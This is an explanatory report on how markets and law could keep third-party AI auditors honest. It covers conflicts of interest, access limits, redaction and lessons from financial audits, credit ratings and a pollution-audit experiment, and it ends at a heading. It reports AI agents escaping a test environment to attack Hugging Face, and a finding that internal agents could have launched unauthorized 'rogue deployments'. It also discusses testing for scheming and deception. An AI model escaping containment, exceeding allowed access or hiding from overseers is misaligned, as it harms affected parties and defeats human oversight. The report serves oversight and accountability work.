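# How markets and law discipline the third-party auditors of AI developers

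## AI auditors and the four pressures on them

An AI auditor is an organisation outside an AI developer that assesses the developer's models, safeguards or compliance with rules and reports a conclusion. Many writers call it an "evaluator" or an "assessor". Demand for this work rose sharply in 2026, after AI systems broke into computers that their makers had never meant them to access. In the best-known case, in July, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks without step-by-step human direction) run by OpenAI escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for several days, as Business Standard recounts. By early December, six large companies had agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors before the end of the year.

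An AI auditor has to report serious flaws that its client would rather keep quiet. The client also controls the auditor's access to the evidence and sometimes its fee, so the auditor might not be candid. Financial auditors, credit rating agencies and the banks that underwrite share offerings have faced similar conflicts of interest for decades, and their record is the best available guide to what might keep AI auditors honest.

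### What an audit examines

Most outside work so far has been model testing. Researchers give a system questions or staged scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains. They may test what the system can do, for instance in hacking or biology, or whether it lies or does things nobody assigned it to do.

Auditing an organisation's practices is a broader job than testing a model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a systematic process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards. The paper warns against "abstraction errors", which it defines as testing one component and treating the result as a verdict on the whole company. For example,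 a model may refuse every dangerous request in a test while the company's security is too weak to stop a thief from copying it, or while staff use a less restricted version internally.

An audit of legal compliance takes its criteria from a statute, so neither the developer nor the auditor can choose them. Little auditing of this kind exists yet, though Illinois will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028 and California has passed a law providing for officially recognised auditors. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), guidance from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, leaves out compliance and lists three uses for outsiders: checking the developer's own tests, testing its safety claims by other methods, and supplying expertise or staff that it lacks. An outsider who supplies staff is closer to a contractor than to an auditor, and some current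 arrangements mix the two roles.

### Who audits AI developers

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the most prominent non-profit. Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, founded it in 2022, and it recently had around 35 employees. It measures how much AI agents can do without human help in software work, hacking and AI research. METR takes no payment from developers for its assessments, but according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have given it free access to models. METR lists fifteen evaluation reports there. It produced twelve in partnership with the developer, including every report on a closed American model. The other three cover models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download.

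Transluce, also a non-profit, studies behaviours such as deception and manipulation and builds tools to study them. Apollo Research specialises in scheming, meaning a model's covert pursuit of aims its developer did not intend. Other organisations, some of them commercial, focus on a single kind of risk. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (November 2025), a review of testing before release, lists SecureBio for biological dangers and Pattern Labs for simulated network attacks. Goodfire, a company that analyses the inner workings of models, will examine OpenAI's models during training. It is a good example of the mixed role because ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's own researchers as the "primary audience".

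Consulting firms have entered the field more recently. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, chose Accenture to evaluate its models and safeguards from inside the company, and each expects to invest at least $1 billion in building capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly. The two firms also share a business group dating from December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Accounting firms would be natural entrants too, since they already audit large companies' controls and the developers' voluntary commitments would not exclude them.

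Two government institutes, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test models before release and, unlike commercial auditors, don't have to sell audits to survive. Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. But the institutes also need developers' consent to get access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes the company's agreements with both as voluntary. A developer that dislikes an institute's findings can't take away its budget, but under such an agreement it could stop giving the institute early access to models.

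### Access and publication

GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, reports in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* that until the autumn of 2026 outsiders had mostly tested models before release through external interfaces. They often had to hurry. *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, includes METR's evaluation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, most of it done in one week in early 2025, and SecureBio's eight days with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026. The British institute received Claude Sonnet 4.5 seven days before launch. The Future of Life Institute recorded that evaluators of that model could publish their own findings only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

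The investigators of the Hugging Face attack had little time inside OpenAI. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that two METR staff and one researcher from another non-profit had two days on site at first and six in the end. They had so much material to review that they had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they rated well below a human researcher's.

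In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed outside evaluators in the company. They would have access comparable to an employee's, watch models during training and speak to staff. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four assessors.

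Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the pilot's limited terms in unusual detail. From early December, Transluce staff have six weeks on site with access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to selected safety tests and records. Transluce says this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers computing costs. OpenAI approves the individual staff members, decides on requests for further access, and may ask for redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may not publish any results about internal-only models. It keeps editorial control, however, and will disclose which access requests OpenAI refused and send an unredacted report to an independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

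Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer, four-month stay at OpenAI by six people with the right to explain publicly the limits on their work. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of another safety research group, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the four assessors can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem free to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. The company also offers access that outsiders rarely had before, including to source code, training data and unfinished models. Still, six weeks is much less than the continuous assessment GovAI recommends, with detailed public reports at least every quarter.

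### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of six companies signed a one-page document called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the signatories included Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. The White House's later statements list xAI under SpaceX.

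The companies committed to four layers of control. Each company will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether a model follows human intentions) during training and deployment. An internal team will check that this monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it reveals. An independent external auditor or evaluator will assess the same controls. An independent committee of the board will receive reports from both the internal team and the external auditor or evaluator.

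The whole accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but National Law Review observes that it carries no penalties and assigns no agency to supervise compliance. The signatories did not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, what the auditor must test or whether anyone outside the company will see the results. They did say it may "make sense to codify these steps" in law over time.

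*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports the deadlines announced on 3 December: each company will hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, and by 31 January 2027 it will have minimum internal standards for its controls in place and aims to have held a board committee meeting on compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors to finish any work. The wording has also changed slightly. In September the companies spoke of an "independent external auditor or evaluator" who would assess their controls. The December statement, as quoted in The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, says they will "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". This may be loose drafting, but a company could satisfy the December wording by paying a firm to run model tests, which is much less than an audit of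 its controls.

OpenAI has presented its four embedded assessors as part of its compliance with the accord. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, finds that plausible but judges that the programme falls short of Altman's own pledge. If he is right on both points, the accord is a weaker commitment than the pledge.

### Why outsiders cannot easily judge an audit

A clean audit report on a new model would look much the same whether the model was sound, the auditor had missed a dangerous flaw, or the auditor had found one and left it out. The evidence that could distinguish these cases is mostly confidential, and Brundage and colleagues note that public information rarely shows whether somebody softened or withheld a negative finding. Comparing auditors does not help much either because, as the Frontier Model Forum concedes, they design their tests differently and have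 no common technical standards.

Even a diligent auditor has to rely on poor tests. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that works on the risk of humans losing control of AI, told NPR that test results are very hard to generalize beyond the specific settings tested. So when a model that passed its audit later causes harm, the auditor can often truthfully say that nobody could have known.

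The accounting scholar Linda DeAngelo gave the standard definition of what is at stake in *Auditor Size and Audit Quality* (1981). Audit quality, for DeAngelo, is the probability, as the market judges it, that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. Carried over to AI, with a serious safety problem in place of the accounting breach:

audit quality = (chance of finding a problem) × (chance of reporting it, once found)

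The quality of an audit is the chance that the auditor finds a serious problem multiplied by the chance that it reports a problem it has found. The first depends on skill, time and access, and the second is a measure of independence. Because they multiply, excellence in one can't make up for weakness in the other. Suppose, using invented figures, that an auditor finds 90% of serious problems and reports 90% of those it finds, for a quality of 81%. If the chance of a serious problem was 30% before the audit, and the auditor never raises false alarms, a clean report lowers that chance to about 8%. If the same auditor reports only half of what it finds, quality falls to 45%, and a clean report lowers the chance only to about 19%. A reader who can't tell the two auditors apart doesn't know how much reassurance a clean report from either should provide.

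### Gatekeepers and the reporting condition

Lawyers call private parties in the auditor's position gatekeepers. Reinier Kraakman's *Gatekeepers: The Anatomy of a Third-Party Enforcement Strategy* (1986) analysed people who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with the wrongdoer, such as an accountant who won't certify the accounts or an underwriter who won't sell the shares. Gatekeepers appeal to legislators because they have less to gain from the misconduct than the wrongdoer does, so a smaller threat may be enough to keep them honest. One of the conditions Kraakman set for relying on gatekeepers is that they can reliably stop the misconduct, whatever other options the wrongdoer has in the market.

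AI auditors do not yet meet that condition. Under the accord, no release depends on an auditor's approval, and a developer that disagrees with one auditor may look for another. An AI auditor can withhold a favorable opinion, but this matters only while customers, investors or officials care about it.

When, then, does it pay an auditor to report a bad finding? A simple inequality, the reporting condition, sets out the trade-off:

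(pR × R) + (pL × L) + (pS × S) > W

- R is the size of the reputational loss the auditor would suffer if its silence came to light, and pR is the chance of suffering it.
- L is the cost of legal liability to people whom the silence harmed, and pL is the chance of having to bear it.
- S is the cost of an official sanction, such as a fine or the loss of a licence, and pS is the chance of receiving one.
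- W is the value of the business and access that the client can withdraw from an auditor that reports.

The left side is the expected penalty for hiding the finding, and the right side, W, is what the auditor loses by disclosing it. If W is larger, an auditor that cares only about its own interests hides the finding.

The chances on the left tend to be small because each penalty depends on several steps. The hidden flaw has to cause a visible failure, somebody has to trace the failure back to the faulty audit (attribution), and a penalty has to follow. If these steps have probabilities of 50%, 20% and 50%, again invented, the chance of a penalty is 5%. With $10 million of future business at risk and only one kind of penalty possible, that penalty would have to exceed $200 million to outweigh that loss. The client can respond without any of these steps because it reads the report before anyone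 else does.

W need not be money. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, but the two plan to follow the six-week pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access. They have not settled the details. The prospect of a second round gives Transluce an incentive to trim its findings, though nothing suggests that it would. Because Transluce's research depends on models that only a few companies have, this incentive may be as strong as a fee.

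The inequality is a simplification. It leaves out professional ethics and mission, which probably explain much of the behaviour of people who joined a safety non-profit. It treats every client as certain to retaliate. It also covers only the second of DeAngelo's factors, so it omits the possibility that an auditor avoids having to choose whether to report a problem by not looking hard for one.

Its terms correspond to four pressures. Pressure from the developer as client is on the right-hand side, and pressure from reputation, private lawsuits and regulators is on the left. The client's pressure usually opposes the other three, but a developer that wants to sell to hospitals or government agencies may prefer a strict auditor, because buyers will give less weight to a lenient auditor's approval.

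## Pressure from the developer being audited

In the reporting condition, W is what the client can take away from the auditor. For an AI auditor, this includes future contracts and fees, access to models to test and staff to interview, and permission to publish. A developer can use several of these to apply pressure before the auditor has found anything to suppress, by limiting what the auditor can examine.

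### The levers a client holds

The prospect of renewal mostly affects what an auditor publishes. An auditor that depends on repeat engagements knows that the developer will read each report before deciding whether to hire it again. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry to CNBC (2026) as "Is my business going to dry up?" The auditor may still disclose a serious flaw but call it a limitation, or move it from the summary to an appendix.

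Fees also affect what an auditor finds. A high fee raises W, but a low fee buys fewer hours, and an auditor that runs out of time misses problems unintentionally. DeAngelo argued in a companion paper, *Auditor Independence, "Low Balling", and Disclosure Regulation* (1981), that competing auditors will bid below cost for a new client and recover the loss in later years. On her account, the first-year discount does no harm in itself, because that money is already spent whatever the auditor reports, and the client can threaten only future profits.

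The audit fee may be the smaller part of what a client pays its auditor. An auditor that also sells consulting to the developer can lose both kinds of income over one report, and it may end up testing safeguards it helped design. Accenture, which is both Anthropic's embedded evaluator and its business partner, is the obvious case to watch. Under the independence requirement in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture as a whole probably meets this requirement, since even $200 million a year from Anthropic would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. But Faculty, the specialist AI business inside Accenture that will do the work, is much smaller, and its managers may depend far more on this one account.

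Developers can limit what auditors test by controlling their access. The Frontier Model Forum's guidance says developers should engage assessors at the times and depths the developers judge most useful, and give them "only the minimum information necessary". Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic has since set up. Evaluators on the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those on the middle tier see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they may challenge in public. Only METR is on the top tier, which adds access similar to an employee's. Six METR staff have company hardware, office space and use of internal systems, but not customer data, legally privileged material or details of model architecture.

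SecureBio, which is on the lowest tier, is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more access and freer publication afterwards. Anthropic has a sensible reason for a probation period, since it can't know in advance whether a new evaluator will keep its secrets. Still, SecureBio is writing a report that needs Anthropic's approval while Anthropic decides whether to move SecureBio to a higher tier.

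Access to staff matters because employees often know where the problems are. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public*, one measure under discussion in October 2026 to protect trade secrets was to have the developer's employees observe embedded teams at work. An engineer would then have to raise any concern in front of a colleague.

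Confidentiality terms can keep a whole audit secret. Reuters saw a contract that can bar an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent. Under the confidentiality policy METR described in February 2026, only the researchers directly involved in work on an unreleased model may know the developer's name. In a pilot that METR ran with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, any company could withdraw without public notice until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Such terms make it easier to recruit developers, but they also let a developer stop an audit that is going badly without the public learning that it began.

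The last source of pressure is the developer's review of an audit before publication. The developer's power over the text varies, and at its strongest it is a veto. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed one part of Anthropic's August report. Anthropic could have blocked the review's publication or removed any passage from it. It did neither, and METR changed only minor wording and some details of method. Even an unused veto can shape a draft, because the writers know the developer can block it.

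Redaction is in principle a weaker form of pressure, though much depends on what the developer removes. Lucas Sato of METR said the public version of its GPT-5 evaluation left out details of a checklist of assurances, longer extracts from the model's reasoning and context about an interim report to OpenAI. He added that these omissions did not affect METR's conclusions or tone. The report on the Hugging Face attack was edited more heavily. According to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки* ("Control instead of safety"), which cites Reuters, OpenAI changed the report's structure, tone and emphasis and removed non-public data, while the researchers maintained that the main conclusions stood. Changes in emphasis matter because many readers of a long technical report will read only the opening pages.

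In September, Amodei promised that evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it did not want approval rights over the full text of reports. By 15 October, Anthropic had given up any veto over METR's findings on risks, incidents and company practices, keeping only the right to make narrow redactions.

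### Future profits from one client, and from the others

DeAngelo's theory explains why the same threat can sway one auditor but not another. An incumbent auditor has an advantage over its rivals because it has already learned the client's systems, and training a replacement would again take the client's time and disrupt its work. The incumbent can therefore charge more than its continuing costs. Economists call this surplus a quasi-rent, and it is specific to the client because the auditor loses it if the relationship ends.

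In *Auditor Size and Audit Quality*, DeAngelo argued that these profits affect an auditor's honesty in two opposite ways. The profits it expects from the client under audit give it a reason to please that client. The profits it expects from its other clients give it a reason not to conceal problems, because it stands to lose those profits if the other clients find out. Other things equal, an auditor with many clients has more to lose by hiding a finding, and less to lose by reporting it, than one with few.

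In a hypothetical example, three auditors each expect future income, after costs, worth $10 million today, and each has found a serious flaw. If an auditor hides the flaw, it has a 10% chance of being found out and losing all of that income. If it reports the flaw, the developer stops hiring it.

| Auditor (all figures invented) | Loss from reporting | Expected loss from hiding | Option that costs less |
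|---|---|---|---|
| One client worth $10 million | $10 million | $1 million | Hiding |
| Twenty clients worth $0.5 million each | $0.5 million | $1 million | Reporting |
| No fees; grants worth $10 million that depend equally on access to four developers | $2.5 million | $1 million | Hiding |

On these assumptions, the auditor's total future income doesn't affect the decision. Reporting is more profitable when the chance of exposure is larger than the client's share of that income. With twenty equal clients, any chance above 5% is enough, but with only one client, exposure would have to be certain.

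This is a problem for AI auditing because the market doesn't have twenty large clients. Six companies signed the White House accord. An auditor that served all six equally would depend on each for 17% of its income, so honesty would be more profitable only if the chance of exposure were above one in six. One of the security measures that Reuters reported would make this worse, because it would bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If developers apply that rule to whole organisations and not only to individual staff, auditors that have several clients will be left with one.

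DeAngelo's argument also assumes that the other clients want an honest auditor, and they may not. Suppose two more of the twenty clients leave because they fear similar treatment. Reporting the flaw then costs $1.5 million, and the auditor does better by hiding it. The few companies at the front of AI development watch one another closely, so an auditor that embarrasses one of them may lose others as clients.

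The auditor that takes no fees is the most interesting of the three, because its funders may want bad news. If a critical report brought in $2 million of new grants, the net cost of reporting would fall from $2.5 million to $0.5 million, and reporting would become the better financial choice. METR, the natural comparison, refuses donations even from developers' employees, though it uses large amounts of free computing credit from the companies. According to CNBC, METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, compared with contributions of $13.6 million in all of 2024. Nothing ties that money to any particular report, but it does suggest that METR's donors did not mind it publishing criticism of a developer during those months. Access is harder to replace than money, because donors cannot supply an unreleased model.

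### Evidence from company audits and credit ratings

Opinion shopping, a client's search for the auditor who will give the most favourable verdict, doesn't require anyone to bend. Take three honest auditors of the 81% quality in the earlier example, each with a 19% chance of giving a flawed model a clean report. A developer that tries all three in confidence and publishes the best result has a 47% chance of obtaining a clean report, provided the auditors' mistakes are independent. (If they use similar tests they will tend to miss the same flaws, and the gain from shopping is smaller.)

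It is hard to establish whether companies succeed in shopping for a better audit opinion, because a company that changes auditors often receives much the same opinion as before. Clive Lennox pointed out in *Do Companies Successfully Engage in Opinion-Shopping?* (2000) that the new opinion should be compared with the one the company would have received had it kept its auditor. Early researchers had instead compared opinions before and after the switch, and took their similarity as a sign that shopping fails. For example, a company in trouble might have a 60% chance of a bad report if it keeps its auditor and a 45% chance if it switches. Switching improves its odds, even though it may still get a bad report.

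Lennox used data on listed British companies to estimate each company's probability of receiving an unfavourable audit report if it kept its auditor and if it switched. Companies tended to make the choice with the lower probability, and his model predicts that they would have received unfavourable reports more often if they had made the opposite choice. This method captures companies that kept a lenient auditor as well as those that switched to one. But Lennox had to infer the reports that companies would have received under the other choice, and something missing from his model, such as private knowledge that a company's finances were recovering, could have influenced both the switch and the opinion. A favourable opinion from a more lenient auditor is also not necessarily wrong.

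Credit ratings offer better evidence of the size of the distortion. In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang studied 916 collateralised debt obligations, which are pools of loans or bonds that a bank cuts into slices, with the safest slice first in line for payment. The issuer wants as much of the pool as possible to carry the top rating, AAA, because AAA slices are the easiest to sell. Griffin and Tang compared the AAA share that a leading agency's model would have allowed with the share the agency approved.

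The agency often approved larger AAA slices than its model allowed, and the pools for which the model allowed the smallest AAA slices got the largest upward adjustments. Factors that might have justified the adjustments explained little of them, and pools with bigger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. Griffin and Tang also found that before April 2007, 91.2% of the AAA-rated pools met only the agency's default standard for AA, one grade lower. After accounting for both the adjustments and the looser default standard, the average AAA slice had only the protection required for a BBB rating, the lowest investment-grade category.

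The study of the rating agency's adjustments comes about as close as research does to measuring how far a gatekeeper departed from its own judgment, though it doesn't identify the motive. Issuers paid the agency, so pressure from them is a plausible explanation, but overconfident analysts in a housing boom might have made similar adjustments. The study was possible only because the agency had a quantitative model with a recorded output. AI auditors generally have no such benchmark, so an outsider couldn't repeat the study on their reports.

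Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn studied competition among credit rating agencies in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011). Moody's and Standard & Poor's had long dominated the rating of American corporate debt when a third agency, Fitch, began to gain market share. Fitch grew faster in some industries than in others, so Becker and Milbourn could compare the two older agencies' ratings across industries and years. Where Fitch had a larger share, the older agencies' ratings were higher and less informative, in that they tracked bond yields less closely and were worse at predicting default. For a typical increase in Fitch's share, ratings rose by only about a tenth to a half of a step (one step is the distance from A to A+).

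Fitch did not enter industries at random, so a link between its market share and ratings could reflect differences between industries rather than competition. *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (Kee-Hong Bae, Jun-Koo Kang and Jin Wang, 2015) controlled for unobserved differences of this kind and found no relation between Fitch's share and ratings. The finding that competition inflates ratings, by making older agencies more accommodating to issuers who can go elsewhere, is therefore less secure than its frequent citation suggests.

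Depending on a client does not always make an auditor lenient. In *Does Size Matter?* (2000), J. Kenneth Reynolds and Jere Francis tested whether local offices of the five largest American accounting firms went easier on clients that were large relative to the office. They found that the auditors treated those clients more conservatively, and attributed this to fear for the firm's reputation. But the firms in their sample had thousands of other clients and faced lawsuits over failed audits, and no specialist AI auditor is in that position.

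### What AI auditors and developers' staff report

No research of this kind exists on AI audits, and there are too few audits to support it, so the evidence is limited to testimony. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in autumn 2026 that auditors are under "soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with developers so that developers will want to keep working with them, as CalMatters reported. Evaluators also tell Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a member of the California State Assembly who worked on the state's new auditor laws, that they must be careful if they hope to be invited back. In Jefferson Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she asked what they avoid saying as a result.

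Saurous was speaking publicly about his own trade, which gives his remark some weight. Bauer-Kahan was relaying what unnamed people had told her. Neither identified a finding that an auditor had dropped.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the product of the four-company pilot, concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", meaning agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very robust. In a note on method, METR explained that its need for strong working relationships had influenced the design of the exercise and some decisions made during it. METR set a relatively high bar for contesting redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. In some cases it left out unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to the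 core assessment.

METR stands by its conclusions, and a careful author might leave out a weak and marginal claim for reasons unrelated to clients. Even so, its account is the best available evidence of client pressure in an AI audit, because METR had no incentive to invent it. The companies had no right to approve the published report, and its headline conclusion was uncomfortable for them. The pressure instead affected the details that would have let a reader tell one company from another, which customers, investors and regulators would need to reward the safer developer.

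Pressure can also fall on employees who give auditors information. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak said publicly that they believed they were dismissed over how they had communicated with outside evaluators, CNBC reported. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. In a statement reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers, cites 'significant breach of trust'* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI had told him orally that his communication with METR was the reason for his dismissal, but had not told him what he had done wrong. He added that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni, who also worked on the investigation, said in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*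 (2026) that OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied sharing any intellectual property.

OpenAI rejects this account. Its research leaders wrote, in a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information" and a breach of trust beyond what the three researchers had described. They said the firings were unrelated to raising safety concerns and that many OpenAI researchers work productively with outside organisations. The Wall Street Journal, quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, had reported an allegation that the three shared confidential information with an outside safety group.

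OpenAI has not published the evidence, so outsiders can't tell whether it enforced a reasonable rule or used one as a pretext. The effect on the remaining staff may be similar either way. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried about searches of their personal phones. Employees who can't tell how much cooperation is permitted will probably tell auditors less, and the auditors will then find less. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals to pull back from METR. That has not happened so far, and OpenAI named METR among its embedded assessors six weeks later.

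### METR's assessment of Anthropic

On 5 November 2026, METR published two documents that an auditor anxious to please might have avoided. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, and that AI's help with the research probably accounted for most of the speed-up.

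METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) was the more pointed of the two. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the discrepancy behind the disagreement. In its public report in August, Anthropic said the speed-up from AI was "not yet" a factor of two. In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. Readers of the public report could not have known how close the estimate was to two.

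Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information. METR could publish its top-level conclusions from the larger assessment, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* notes that the cuts included the analysis of what might slow further acceleration. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up its competitors, which is a serious concern because a detailed account of what drives faster progress could help them. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, defended the decision on the same grounds in a post carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), but accepted that it "makes it harder for others to check METR's work".

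When a report is redacted, readers get a verdict and have to trust the people who reached it. METR acknowledged that the public must rely on its judgment far more than is ideal for questions of this importance. In financial audit, a bare verdict means something because accountants share rules for reaching it. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might undermine human control. If she is right, a second expert with the same evidence might reach a different verdict, and redaction prevents anyone from finding out.

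These publications show that METR is not wholly under Anthropic's control, since METR published criticism of a developer on which it depends for access, and Anthropic let through a damaging comparison between its private and public reports. But Anthropic had little reason to dislike the main finding. Amodei had already warned in September about the pace of AI development, McCandlish said that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and news of rapid progress is unlikely to hurt a company that is preparing to go public. The publications also cannot show whether METR left anything out, because an auditor that was frank only about matters its client would tolerate could have a very similar record.

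Anthropic's treatment of METR after earlier criticism is more informative. In May 2026 METR judged that a previous Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the same risk, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with too few respondents and badly framed questions. Five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than any other evaluator. In this case, at least, METR did not lose its role as an evaluator for reporting a bad finding.

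The timing complicates the lesson, because the Hugging Face attack, Amodei's pledge and the White House accord all came between May and October, and by then Anthropic would have looked terrible if it had dropped the best-known evaluator in the field. METR's prominence probably made W smaller, because Anthropic could not have retaliated quietly. A little-known evaluator on the lowest tier of access, whose reports need the developer's approval, lacks that protection.

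## Changing who chooses and pays the auditor

A developer has power over its auditor mainly because it picks the auditor, controls its access and often pays it. The obvious remedy is to give some of those decisions to someone else. The best evidence that this can work comes from a field experiment on factory pollution in India.

### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories in the state of Gujarat with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state's pollution regulator a yearly environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the wastewater and chimney smoke. The rules looked strict because auditors needed recertification every two years, could serve a factory for at most three years in a row, and risked losing their certificates for false reports.

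The pollution audits were nearly worthless. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) found in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking measurements at all. The regulator distrusted the reports and gave them only a token review.

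Working with the regulator, the researchers took all 473 eligible plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and put about half of them, chosen at random, under a reformed system for 2009 and 2010. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small margin.
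- Technicians from independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these repeats backchecks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the backchecks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

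Near the end of the second year, the same colleges made surprise backchecks at plants still under the old system. The plants' auditors had reported 7% of readings for suspended particles, a harmful component of smoke, as above the legal limit, compared with 59% in the backchecks. Nearly three quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the backcheck readings. Across all pollutants, these auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

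The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, mostly by changing how auditors behaved rather than by attracting more honest ones. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant assigned to it than at a plant that had hired it. Some false reporting continued. In the reformed group, 39% of the auditors' particle readings fell just under the limit, compared with 14% of the backcheck readings.

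About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants under the reformed system. This difference is partly due to a few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group, and capping the most extreme readings lowers the estimate to between 0.11 and 0.14. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Honest audits probably reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where the reading was under one and a half times the limit.

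The reform changed both sides of the inequality in the reporting condition. Plants could neither dismiss their auditors nor withhold their fees, which left them little leverage, so W fell. Backchecks made false reports more likely to be caught, and accuracy pay penalized them even if no disaster had occurred.

### What carries over from smoke to AI

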